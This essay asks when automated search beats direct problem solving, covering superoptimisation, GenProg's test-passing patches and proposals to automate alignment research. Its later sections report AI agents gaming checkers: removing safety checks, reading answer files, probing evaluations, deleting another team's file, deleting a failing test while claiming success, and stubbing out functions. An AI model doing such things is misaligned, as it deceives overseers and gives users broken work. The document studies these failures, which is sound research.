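# When automated search beats direct problem solving, and what that implies for automating alignment research

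## Solving a problem directly and automating the search for its solution

People can try to solve a hard technical problem directly, by working on it themselves or by asking an AI model for the answer. They can also build a system that generates many candidate solutions, tests each one and keeps those that pass, which is called automated search or the meta-level approach. Mathematicians, programmers and machine-learning researchers have used automated search for decades. It has settled some questions on which direct effort had stalled, but it has also used large amounts of computing with little or no result. Since 2022, some AI researchers have wanted to apply it to alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend and of finding out whether they do.

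For example, Leonhard Euler conjectured in the eighteenth century that it takes at least five fifth powers to add up to another fifth power. The question stayed open until 1966, when Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin used a computer to search sums of four fifth powers and found that 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224. If Euler had been right, though, the same program could have run forever without settling the question.

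### The parts of a search, and its levels

Every such system has a generator, which proposes candidates, and a checker, which accepts, rejects or scores them. For Lander and Parkin, the generator ran through whole numbers and the checker did exact arithmetic. In recent systems the generator is usually a large language model, and the checker may be a program that verifies proofs, a suite of software tests, a benchmark or a human judge. Every system also has a budget, which limits the computing time, money or tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) the search can use. Finally, it has a formulation, which is the human choice of what counts as a candidate and what the checker measures. Lander and Parkin, for example, chose to look for a counterexample rather than a proof.

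How a problem is formulated can matter more than the search for its solution. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied systems like Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly revises earlier programs. One test problem was to lower a bound in an inequality from mathematical analysis. Under the published formulation, search lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then reformulated the problem themselves so that candidates came from a larger class of functions. All three methods they tried, two of them very crude, then reached 0.3482 for the same $20. On these figures, the new formulation lowered the bound about twenty times as much as the search had.

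One can work on a problem at three levels. Someone looking for a proof of Euler's conjecture is working on the problem directly. Lander and Parkin's program searched over solutions. The third level is to search over search methods, by having a machine write many search programs, run each one and keep those that find the most. Code-rewriting systems often do this, because the programs the language model writes may themselves search through numbers for a good answer. Testing a candidate takes more computation at this level, since scoring one search method means running a whole search.

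The best-known general argument for moving up these levels is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which the reinforcement-learning researcher Rich Sutton reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit computation end up far ahead of methods built on human knowledge. In 1997 massive search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of chess. Search combined with learning from self-play succeeded in Go twenty years later. Statistical methods overtook hand-built linguistic knowledge in speech recognition, and computer vision dropped its hand-designed features. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, but over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers therefore build in what they know, which helps in the short term but leads to a plateau. Sutton advised building in "only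 the meta-methods that can find and capture this arbitrary complexity".

Sutton's argument concerns the long run, and it leaves open whether a given team with this year's budget should automate the search for a solution or work one out directly. His examples also came with easy and nearly exact ways to check a solution, which the essay does not discuss. The rules of chess and Go determine who won, and for a recording or a photograph someone can write down the right answer in advance.

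### How far to trust an accepted answer

Suppose a share p of the generator's candidates is correct. The checker passes a correct candidate with probability s and a wrong one with probability f. Then a share ps of all candidates is correct and passes, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. These last are false acceptances. The probability that an accepted candidate is correct is therefore

ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

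Take s = 1 and f = 0.01, a checker that never turns away a right answer and catches 99 wrong ones in 100. If one candidate in a thousand is correct, then 100,000 candidates contain 100 correct ones, which all pass, and 99,900 wrong ones, of which 999 pass. An accepted answer is right about 9% of the time. If only one candidate in 100,000 is correct, the figure drops to about 0.1%. Smaller values of f change the picture completely:

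| Share of candidates correct (p) | f = 0.01 | f = 0.0001 | f = 0.000001 | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9% | 91% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 9% | 91% | 100% |

When f is exactly zero, as in Lander and Parkin's arithmetic, the rarity of correct candidates only increases the search budget needed. Missing some correct answers is a much smaller fault than accepting wrong ones. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) notes that when there are many candidates, a checker can miss some good ones as long as the ones it accepts are reliably correct.

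The formula does not depend on the number of candidates, so a bigger budget cannot raise the value it gives. Iyengar (2026) showed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that when a system draws N candidates and submits a random one of those accepted, its chance of being right rises with N towards that value but does not exceed it. In the example with p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, a run of 10,000 candidates will almost certainly include a correct answer, but the submitted answer will still be wrong 91% of the time. Real systems also generate correct answers that they fail to select. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, made repeated attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems, at least one attempt was correct on 98% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct on only about 43%.

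Adding checkers can help. *Odds Law* (2026) shows that each independent check multiplies the odds of correctness by s/f, so two independent checks with f = 0.01 are equivalent to one with f = 0.0001. This gain depends on the checks being independent. Iyengar examined eight language models as judges of mathematics answers and found that a third of the 11,015 wrong answers got past at least six of them. Using the majority of nine judgements instead of a single judgement slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of hard science questions, the same procedure cut it by a quarter, so whether more judges help has to be measured case by case.

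### Why harder problems need stricter checkers

Accepted answers are right at least nine times in ten only if f is at most about a ninth of p. If correct candidates become a thousand times rarer, the checker has to accept a thousand times fewer wrong ones for accepted answers to stay as reliable.

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the effect on short programming tasks. They let language models try each task repeatedly until a solution passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, then put those solutions through a much more thorough set of tests. Weaker models' passing solutions were wrong more often. For many of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. When the researchers subtracted four points for each wrong solution accepted and added one for each correct one, with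 no penalty for extra attempts, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined.

Their explanation is that repeated failures are evidence that the task is hard. In their simplified model, with values measured for Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy (each attempt succeeds with probability 0.87), 42% are hard (0.13), and f is 0.25. The formula then gives an accepted answer 96% reliability on an easy task and 37% on a hard one. Most easy tasks get an accepted answer on the first attempt, so the tasks that remain are mostly hard. An answer accepted on the first attempt is therefore right 84% of the time, compared with 58% on the second and 42% on the third.

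Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, had human experts re-grade mathematics solutions that an automatic checker had passed. Among problems where two attempts were enough to get a pass, 28% of the passing solutions were wrong. The share rose to 35% where it took three or four attempts and 49% where it took five to eight. Two language models that re-graded the hardest group marked only 24% and 13% of the solutions wrong, so a team that used either model to audit its checker would have greatly underestimated how many passing solutions were wrong.

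The value of f also depends on the model generating the answers. Iyengar found that 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, passed one benchmark's tests, compared with 31% of those written by GPT-4o. This is plausibly because a stronger model's wrong programs are closer to correct. Accepted answers from stronger models are still right more often, because p rises too, but anyone who measured f with an older generator needs to measure it again.

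### Search that optimises against the checker

The discussion so far has assumed a generator that doesn't use the checker's scores, but many search systems keep the highest-scoring candidates and generate variations on them. A wrong candidate with a high score then leads to many more wrong candidates. As the search proceeds, a growing share of the wrong candidates pass the checker, so a value of f measured beforehand on ordinary candidates makes the result look more trustworthy than it is. Raising the score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

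*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports a stark case of programs scoring well without doing the task, which was to schedule 300 database transactions for the highest throughput. The winning program scored five times the baseline by placing three transactions and leaving out the other 297. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all left out transactions in this way, and over a third of all candidates scored about as high. When Oved and colleagues counted only schedules that placed every transaction, that search method's advantage over plain repeated sampling fell from a factor of 5.06 to 1.02.

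Selecting the top scorer can mislead even when no candidate exploits a flaw in the evaluation, because a high score on a noisy evaluation is partly luck. Gideoni and colleagues studied searches for ways to chain language-model calls to solve competition mathematics problems, where each design's score rested on only three evaluations. The chosen designs lost much of their accuracy on new problems and did worse than a simple majority vote. Repeating the evaluation reduces this noise, but it doesn't fix a test suite that accepts a wrong program, because the suite will accept that program every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) makes this distinction for models trained against software tests, and cites an audit of two public benchmarks in which 25 to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

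### What a fair comparison requires

Showing that search beats direct work on a problem requires giving both the same budget, measured in a unit that reflects the resources used. Studies of program-rewriting systems have usually counted candidate programs. Oved and colleagues replayed 600 runs and found that one candidate from such a system uses about six times as many tokens as one program sampled afresh. At equal tokens, and with the exploits removed, these systems beat plain sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. In the other three, all on one geometry problem, they won by 23 to 28%. They were still improving when the comparison ended, so these margins may be too low. Comparing methods at only one budget can also mislead. *Evolution or Illusion?*, a companion paper by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), reports a task on which the method that looked worst with one starting run was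 best with forty.

Automated search must be compared with a strong baseline. Gideoni and colleagues tested two methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Sampling independent programs matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, a purpose-built system, on four problems, and showing the model some of its earlier programs did so on six. When the comparison is with human effort, the baseline should be experts who seriously tried to solve the problem, because a problem can stay open for decades if few people care about it.

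The time a search takes should include preparation. Someone has to write the formulation and the checker, and they often put expert hints into the instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles into a square includes the best known result and advice on promising arrangements. All three runs with that prompt reached the system's previously published bound, but only one in three did with a bare description of the problem. If a team spends a year building a checker and the machine then finds the answer overnight, the search took just over a year.

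Finally, the comparison needs a held-out test on data or settings that the search never used. Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed the failures they found if they had used the same tests both to filter solutions and to evaluate them. Li (2026) argues in *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* that passing tests shows only that a program satisfies the constraints someone wrote down, and that researchers need further evidence for any broader claim.

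### The plan to automate alignment research

Alignment research includes devising training methods that make AI models follow human intent, finding ways to supervise models on tasks that people cannot easily judge, and testing models for hidden faults. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed handing most of this work to AI. They thought a solution that would hold for indefinitely capable systems was probably very hard to find, so they aimed for a system aligned well enough to do alignment research faster and better than people, who would increasingly review its output. The proposal relies on the belief that evaluating alignment research is "substantially easier than producing it". If so, having many AI-generated proposals helps, because people can pick out the good ones. Critics doubt that people can judge such work reliably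 enough. Leike, Schulman and Wu also acknowledged that the least capable models able to help might already be too dangerous if poorly aligned.

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date and four years to solve the core technical problems. The team's goal was to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then scale it up with vast amounts of computing power. Speed is a large part of the appeal. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argues that the work may be huge and the time short, while human researchers are slow and scarce. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview also from July 2023, Leike said that progress in machine learning would automate the design and running of experiments anyway, but that alignment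 researchers would have to work out how to automate the choice of what to pursue next. Experiments often produce a score, but it is much less clear how to check a choice of research direction. OpenAI's standard of success for the whole problem included evidence and arguments that convince the machine-learning and safety community, which leaves the final check to human judges.

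## Searching for short machine-code programs

A short piece of machine code is much easier to check than a choice of research direction, and automated search has been beating skilled programmers at writing it since the 1980s. Machine code is the list of basic instructions that a processor carries out, such as adding two numbers or copying one into a register (one of the processor's few internal storage slots). Most programmers write in higher-level languages and use a compiler to translate their programs into machine code. Compilers improve this code by applying many small rewriting rules, which usually produces a good program but often not the best possible one. Superoptimisation is the search for the shortest or fastest program that does the same job as a given one.

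### Trying every program in order of length

Massalin (1987), in *Superoptimizer*, used a simple generator. It tried every program of one instruction from a chosen set, then every program of two, and so on, and stopped at the first that matched the original. Because it tried shorter programs first, no shorter program built from the same instructions could match the original.

One target was the sign function, which returns 1 for a positive number x, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler of the time needed nine instructions. Most programmers needed eight and clever ones six. The search found a program of four:

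1. Double x. This sets the carry flag, a one-bit store for overflow, to 1 if x was negative and to 0 otherwise.
2. Subtract a second register from itself, and then subtract the carry. The register now holds −1 if x was negative and 0 otherwise.
3. Negate the doubled x. The carry flag is now 1 unless x was zero.
4. Double the second register and add the carry.

A negative x gives −2 + 1 = −1, zero gives 0 + 0 = 0, and a positive x gives 0 + 1 = 1.

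The speed of checking candidate programs limited the search. Massalin's first version compared programs exactly, by expanding them into logical formulas. It checked about 40 programs a second, which was fast enough to search programs of up to three instructions. The next version ran each candidate on a few well-chosen inputs, which almost every wrong program fails immediately, and tested 50,000 a second. Massalin inspected the programs that passed by hand and had yet to find a wrong one. Programs of 12 instructions still took several hours, and the method worked poorly on code that uses pointers into memory. Five years later, in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*, Granlund and Kenner (1992) remarked that hardly anyone had mentioned the technique since.

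### Random edits, tests and a proof

Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, gave up the guarantee of finding the shortest program in order to reach longer ones. Their system, STOKE, rewrites code without loops for x86 processors, the kind in most PCs and servers. It works like this:

1. Run the original program on 32 random inputs and record the results.
2. Make one random edit to the current candidate. The edit changes an instruction's operation, changes what it operates on, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction with a random one or with nothing.
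3. Run the edited program on the test inputs and compute a cost. The cost counts the output bits that are wrong, adds penalties for errors such as illegal memory access, and adds an estimate of running time.
4. Keep the edit if the cost falls. If the cost rises by Δ, keep it with probability exp(−βΔ). STOKE uses β = 0.1, so an edit that raises the cost by 10 survives 37% of the time, which lets the search pass through worse programs on the way to better ones.
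5. When a candidate passes every test, ask an automatic theorem prover whether any starting state would make the two programs give different results. If there is none, the programs are equivalent. If the prover finds one, add it to the tests and continue.

STOKE needs both tests and proofs. On most benchmarks the prover made fewer than 100 comparisons a second, while STOKE could run nearly 500,000 tests in that time. Tests also show how close a candidate is to correct, whereas a proof gives only a yes or no. The proof then rules out wrong candidates that pass the tests, as long as the prover's model of the processor is accurate. To keep the prover fast, Schkufza and colleagues had it treat 64-bit multiplication as an unknown operation that returns equal results for equal inputs. This can make the prover reject a correct rewrite but not accept a wrong one.

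STOKE's main demonstration was a multiplication routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. The standard compiler gcc, with full optimisation, built a 128-bit product out of four smaller multiplications. STOKE found an 11-instruction program that uses a single wide multiplication. It ran 1.6 times as fast as gcc's version and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten version.

No sequence of small improvements leads from the compiler's code to this program, because adding part of a new algorithm alongside the old one only slows the program down. An early version of STOKE therefore matched the compiler's code but rarely matched the experts' code. Schkufza and colleagues added a first phase that starts from random instructions and ignores speed. They also gave partial credit for a correct value in the wrong register. Without that credit, the search did only slightly better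 than random guessing in the time the improved search needed to succeed.

The method fails when partial credit is misleading. One of the 25 bit-manipulation problems tested was to round a number up to the next power of two. The right answer contains a single 1 bit, so a program that always returns zero is wrong by only one bit per test, but it contains nothing that helps build the real solution. STOKE could not construct a correct program from scratch for this problem or for two others with the same property, although editing the compiled code still gave good results for all three.

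### AlphaDev: sorting as a game

Library sorting functions break long lists into very short ones and call small routines to sort those. Researchers at Google DeepMind set out to shorten the routines for three, four and five items. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi et al., 2023) describes their system, AlphaDev, which plays a single-player game where each move adds one instruction to a program. Its input is the program so far and the contents of the registers and memory after that program has run on the test inputs. It earns reward for correct outputs and for a short or fast program. A neural network suggests moves and guides a tree search, as in AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier system for chess and Go.

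AlphaDev found a program that sorts three items in 17 instructions, one fewer than the best human version. The human version is a sorting network, a fixed series of steps that each compare two values and swap them if necessary. Its last part computes the smallest of three values, A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so AlphaDev's program saves an instruction by computing only the smaller of A and B. For four items, AlphaDev's program and the best human version both use 28 instructions. For five, AlphaDev's uses 42 and the human version uses 46.

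The maintainers of LLVM's C++ library, which millions of people use, accepted the new routines. This was the first change to that part of the library in over a decade. Sorting became up to 70% faster for lists of five items but only about 1.7% faster for lists of more than 250,000, where the small routines account for little of the work. Mankowitz and colleagues credit both the saved instruction and the absence of branches, where the processor has to predict which instruction comes next. Sorting networks were already free of branches, so part of the gain came from a known technique.

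Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a three-day exhaustive search proving that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three items. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) then presented a 14-instruction program that uses a loop and a 15-instruction program that uses a lookup table and has no branches. Both rely on instructions outside the small set that AlphaDev could use, so the exhaustive search had established the 17-instruction minimum only for its own formulation of the problem. Neri also wrote a routine in ordinary C++ that compiles to 18 instructions, one more than AlphaDev's, and measured it running 1.06 to 1.29 times as fast as AlphaDev's.

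### Cheaper searches that matched AlphaDev

Mankowitz and colleagues tested their method, AlphaDev, against a version of STOKE's random search. The random search failed when it started from scratch, but when it started from a good sorting network, it matched AlphaDev for three, four and five items and used less computation. AlphaDev still did better on routines for lists of varying length, which need branches. In programs with branches, length is a poor guide to speed.

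Ullrich and Hack (2025) returned to enumeration in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, using an ordinary notebook computer. The lengths below exclude instructions that move items between memory and registers. The AlphaDev times are the published figures from specialised AI hardware.

| Items | Shortest known program | Possible programs of that length | Orderings to check | Enumeration | AlphaDev |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
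| 3 | 11 | about 10²⁰ | 6 | 0.1 seconds | 6 minutes |
| 4 | 20 | about 10⁴⁰ | 24 | 2.4 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 5 | about 33 | about 10⁷¹ | 120 | 11 minutes | about 17 hours |

The search tracks what a partial program does to every possible ordering of the input and treats two programs with the same effect as one. It drops a program that has overwritten one of the numbers or can no longer finish within the allowed length. A harsher rule drops any program that leaves more distinct arrangements of the numbers than the best program one instruction shorter. For three numbers, the search took 219 seconds when it only merged equivalent programs, and a tenth of a second with the best combination of rules.

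Because enumeration takes so little compute, Ullrich and Hack could find all 5,602 shortest programs for three items and time each one. The slowest took almost twice as long as the fastest, although all have 11 instructions. The fastest took 5.8 milliseconds on their benchmark, and AlphaDev's took 6.7. A simple hand-written version that the compiler translated without branches took 6.6 milliseconds, and a similar one with branches took 27.7. On this evidence, avoiding branches matters far more for speed than saving the last instruction. For five items, their best program took 14.8 milliseconds, against 16.2 for AlphaDev's.

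So these problems didn't require an elaborate system, much as simple baselines matched AlphaEvolve-style systems on many mathematical problems. But a generic search wasn't enough either. In Ullrich and Hack's tests, STOKE couldn't find a program to sort even three items, and none of the general-purpose solvers they tried could find one for four. One solver's time for three items fell from 247 seconds to under one when they restated the goal and banned redundant comparisons. Allowing x86 instructions that directly return the smaller or larger of two values also helped. With these, a standard sorting network for five items took 12.2 milliseconds, less than the best program that search had found under AlphaDev's formulation, and a new search found a program that took 10.7.

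This result supports using human knowledge, contrary to Sutton's lesson, but the problems are tiny and the comparison isn't entirely fair to AlphaDev. Ullrich and Hack designed their rules specifically for branch-free sorting, and did so after AlphaDev had shown that shorter programs existed. AlphaDev also handled branches, and it produced a routine for decoding integers that ran about three times as fast as the human benchmark.

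The methods that used little compute also depended on a strict checker. When Ullrich and Hack let a solver test only some of the orderings for four items, it produced a program in 23 minutes, but every program it returned was wrong. They argue that testing all orderings of distinct numbers is sufficient, since the programs contain no constants. Strictly, the tests should also include ties, because a program might copy one number if it is smaller and the other if it is larger, but copy neither when the two are equal.

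### Why success stopped at short programs

With four kinds of instruction and four registers, each instruction has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible forms, so adding one multiplies the number of programs by 64. At Massalin's 50,000 tests a second, trying every 11-instruction program would take about 47 million years. Ullrich and Hack's rules cut the search to about 7,000 partial programs, but such rules rely on regularities of sorting and don't carry over to arbitrary code. Ruling out shorter programs is also much harder than finding a good one. Ullrich and Hack found a 20-instruction program to sort four items in seconds, then needed two weeks to show that 19 instructions are too few.

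An exact checker does not remove this obstacle. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an AI research agent that spent over two and a half hours trying to improve a 31-input sorting network with 180 compare-and-swap steps. A sorting network is correct if it sorts every sequence of zeros and ones, and the agent could check all 2³¹ sequences in about 8 to 15 seconds. The agent found no improvement, but all its searches started from the existing record with part of the network fixed, so a shorter network may still exist.

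Proving equivalence also gets harder as programs grow. For code without loops, a prover can turn each instruction into a formula and chain the formulas together, but STOKE's prover could not handle two or more exact 64-bit multiplications. Memory adds to the difficulty, because even 256 bytes have 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible states. In a program with loops, the number of steps depends on the input, so there is no fixed chain of formulas. No algorithm can decide equivalence for such programs in every case.

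### Language models and longer programs

Language models have since taken superoptimisation to much longer programs, but without the proof. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, collected 8,072 programs from coding competitions. The programs average 130 lines of machine-level code and include loops, and gcc had already optimised them at its highest setting. Claude Opus 4 did best of the 23 existing models tested, and its versions passed all the tests for 51.5% of the evaluation programs. The average speed-up was 1.43×, counting each failure as no change.

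Wei and colleagues then trained a small open model by reinforcement learning, with a reward equal to the speed-up if the program passed every test and zero otherwise. Its output passed every test for 95% of the programs, with an average speed-up of 1.46. Taking the fastest correct program from eight attempts raised the average to 1.93. The trained model still depended on the compiler and produced nothing that would compile when given only the C source, though newer models may well do better.

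The checker ran about nine tests per program, because existing equivalence checkers could not handle the loops and branches. In roughly a quarter of the passing rewrites analysed, Claude Opus 4 had removed the stack-protection check, which compilers insert to stop a program when something has overwritten part of its memory. The check does nothing in normal operation, so ordinary tests can't detect that it is missing. A proof that both programs give the same results on valid inputs would also miss the removal, unless the definition of equivalence included that protection.

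## Program repair judged by test suites

Claude Opus 4 could remove a safety check from a program because no test depended on the check. More than a decade earlier, the same weakness in tests had produced an apparent breakthrough in automatic bug fixing. Most large programs come with a test suite, and developers often record a bug as a test that fails. A simple way to search for a fix is to keep changing the program until every test passes.

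### GenProg

In 2012 Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, tried this on 105 defects from eight open-source programs, which had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests between them. Their system, GenProg, works like this:

1. Run the tests and record which statements each one executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1, and one that passing tests also execute gets 0.1. Statements that no test reaches get zero.
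2. Create a population of random patches. Each edit picks a statement according to the weights and deletes it, inserts a copy of another statement before it, or replaces it with such a copy.
3. Score each patch by the number of tests it passes, counting the originally failing tests double. To save time, use only a sample of the other tests.
4. Favour the patches with higher scores, combine them in pairs and mutate the results.
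5. Stop when a patch passes the whole test suite.

GenProg only copies code from elsewhere in the same program and never writes new statements, on the assumption that programs already contain the code needed to repair them.

Le Goues and colleagues reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects. All the runs together cost $403 in rented computing, or $7.32 per repair, and a successful run took 96 minutes on average. The work, described in SIGEVO's *Scalable Human Competitive Software Repair* (2012), won a bronze award for results that compete with human performance. Le Goues and colleagues compared their cost per repair with the roughly $17 that the backup company Tarsnap had paid outsiders for each non-trivial fix. GenProg's price included no review, whereas Tarsnap's developers had reviewed every submission by hand.

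### What the accepted patches did

Three years later, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined the published patches. They also examined patches from two related systems: AE, which tries single edits systematically, and RSRepair, which replaces GenProg's evolutionary search with random search. The last row of the table shows Kali, their own system.

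| System | Defects attempted | Reported as fixed | Correct output on every test input | Actually fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 105 | 55 | 18 | 2 |
| AE | 105 | 54 | 27 | 3 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 24 | 10 | 2 |
| Kali | 105 | – | 27 | 3 |

For 37 of GenProg's 55 reported repairs, no patch even gave the right output on the existing test inputs. Faults in the scripts that ran the tests let these patches pass. For libtiff, a library for handling image files, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only the program's exit code, which signals whether it finished without reporting an error, and not the image it produced. For PHP, a programming language, the test script was itself a PHP program, and GenProg ran it on the patched version of PHP, so a patch could affect its own test results. One accepted patch, which Qi and colleagues showed in their conference slides, made PHP exit immediately with the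 code for success.

Another 16 defects had patches that gave the right output on every test input but were still wrong. One was in libtiff's check for integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. The developers had written the check incorrectly, and one test wrongly triggered it. GenProg's patches removed the check, which made that test pass. The other tests still passed because none contained an input that should trigger the check. But removing it reopened a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff that let a remote attacker run code of their choice.

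Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or making a function or program stop early. One patch to the compression program gzip left it unable to decompress ordinary files. GenProg's two correct repairs also deleted code, and they were correct because the developers had fixed those defects the same way.

Test suites like these can work well enough for human programmers, who know what the program is for and don't usually fix a broken feature by removing it. The developers had written most of these tests to catch human mistakes, and GenProg made different ones, so this is another case where a checker's rate of false acceptance depends on the generator.

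Human readers did not necessarily catch the problem either. In an earlier study, developers answered maintenance questions about code with some of GenProg's patches as accurately as they did for code with human-written patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues found no sign in the study that any developer had noticed the patches were wrong. They suggested that the patches were easy to maintain because most of them just removed code.

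### Stronger tests, and a system that only deletes

Qi and colleagues then repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on the defects it had patched incorrectly. It found 13 new patches, all wrong, for two of the defects. After they added a test for each of those two defects, it found no patches.

In the false-acceptance formula, the share of correct candidates, p, was close to zero for most of these defects. Stricter tests could remove the false acceptances but couldn't produce a repair that the generator was unable to propose. A later system, SPR, searched a different set of patches that included correct ones for 20 of the 105 defects. GenProg could have built those patches for only three of the 20. Qi and colleagues also cite a study of more than 7,000 human code changes, which found that programmers could have assembled only 3 to 17% of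 them from existing lines.

The score also gave GenProg little guidance. Most defects had a single failing test, so the original program already passed every test but one, and a patch halfway to a repair scored no better. Without the partial credit that guided STOKE, GenProg's evolutionary search could easily become random. RSRepair's developers reported that random search found patches faster than GenProg.

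Qi and colleagues built Kali to see how well deletion alone would work. Kali takes the 500 statements it ranks as most likely to be involved in a defect and tries three kinds of change: forcing a condition to be always true or always false, making a function return early, and deleting a statement. This gives fewer than 1,700 candidates per defect, and Kali usually found a patch within tens of minutes. As the table shows, it fixed at least as many defects as the other systems. Unlike GenProg, it didn't need someone to first name the file containing the defect.

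Kali was meant as a baseline, not a serious repair tool, although its patches often pointed to the faulty code. Its results showed that passing these test suites was very weak evidence of an ability to repair programs. Running such a crude baseline before the 2012 experiment would have taken little effort and might have exposed the problem.

Not all automatic repair fails this way. Qi and colleagues expected that deletion would get past the tests less often if they covered the faulty feature more thoroughly. They also reported that Prophet, a system that learned from human patches which candidates to prefer, correctly fixed 14 of the same 105 defects. Prophet had a better set of candidates and used information beyond the tests.

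### Coding agents and flawed evaluations

Language models can write new code, so they propose correct repairs far more often than GenProg did. They can also find more elaborate ways to get past a checker. In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster programs for graphics processors. Its reported speed-ups came partly from a flaw in the evaluation that let some programs pass the correctness check without doing the required work.

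Cheating can raise a benchmark score considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at security puzzles that require finding a hidden string of text. With the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution or reading the answer from the evaluation's own files. Excluding those passes lowers the average to 26.1%. The strictest instructions cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but also shifted it from searching the web towards probing the evaluation system. Four models cheated more under some of the stricter instructions.

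Sharing results between agents can make this worse. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents. Agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and a third of them cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. These results suggest that search systems that build on earlier candidates should not show rejected exploits to the generator. AI agents doing alignment research have reward-hacked too.

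How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The measure covers more than passing tests dishonestly. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using.

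These rates are per run, and a search may make thousands of runs and keep the best. At 0.8%, a thousand runs would contain about eight cheats. If cheating scores higher than honest work, the search will select one of those eight.

Measuring how often agents cheat is difficult because people and language models both miss cheats when they read through an agent's work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants loopholes in coding tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. The count is reliable for the planted loopholes, but an agent may still find others.

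Serious cases appear to be less common in everyday use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted a test it could not get to work and then reported that it had updated them all.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

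A project from May 2026 relied on a test suite for a much larger job and did far better. Bun is a widely used program that runs and packages JavaScript code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rules out many common memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The work would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year, though nobody did the port by hand for comparison. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

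Bun's tests are in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, and don't depend on the language Bun itself is written in, so the same suite could test both versions. It had about 60,000 tests, which made over a million individual checks, while GenProg's benchmark had 12 tests for gzip's 491,000 lines. An agent that left out a feature of Bun was therefore much more likely to fail a test. Having many tests isn't enough by itself, since PHP had 8,471 and GenProg's patches still passed by interfering with the test script. Sumner confirmed by hand that Bun's tests were running, and the agents didn't skip or delete any.

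The old program was the second part. Agents translated its 1,448 files one at a time, following a written guide to which Rust construct should replace each Zig one. Two other agents then reviewed each new file, looking for reasons it was wrong. The Rust compiler was a third part, and at one stage it reported about 16,000 errors for the agents to work through.

Even so, the agents at first behaved rather like Kali. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins, which the compiler accepted. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. Sumner noticed this while reading their output. A new rule required the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the behaviour stopped within hours.

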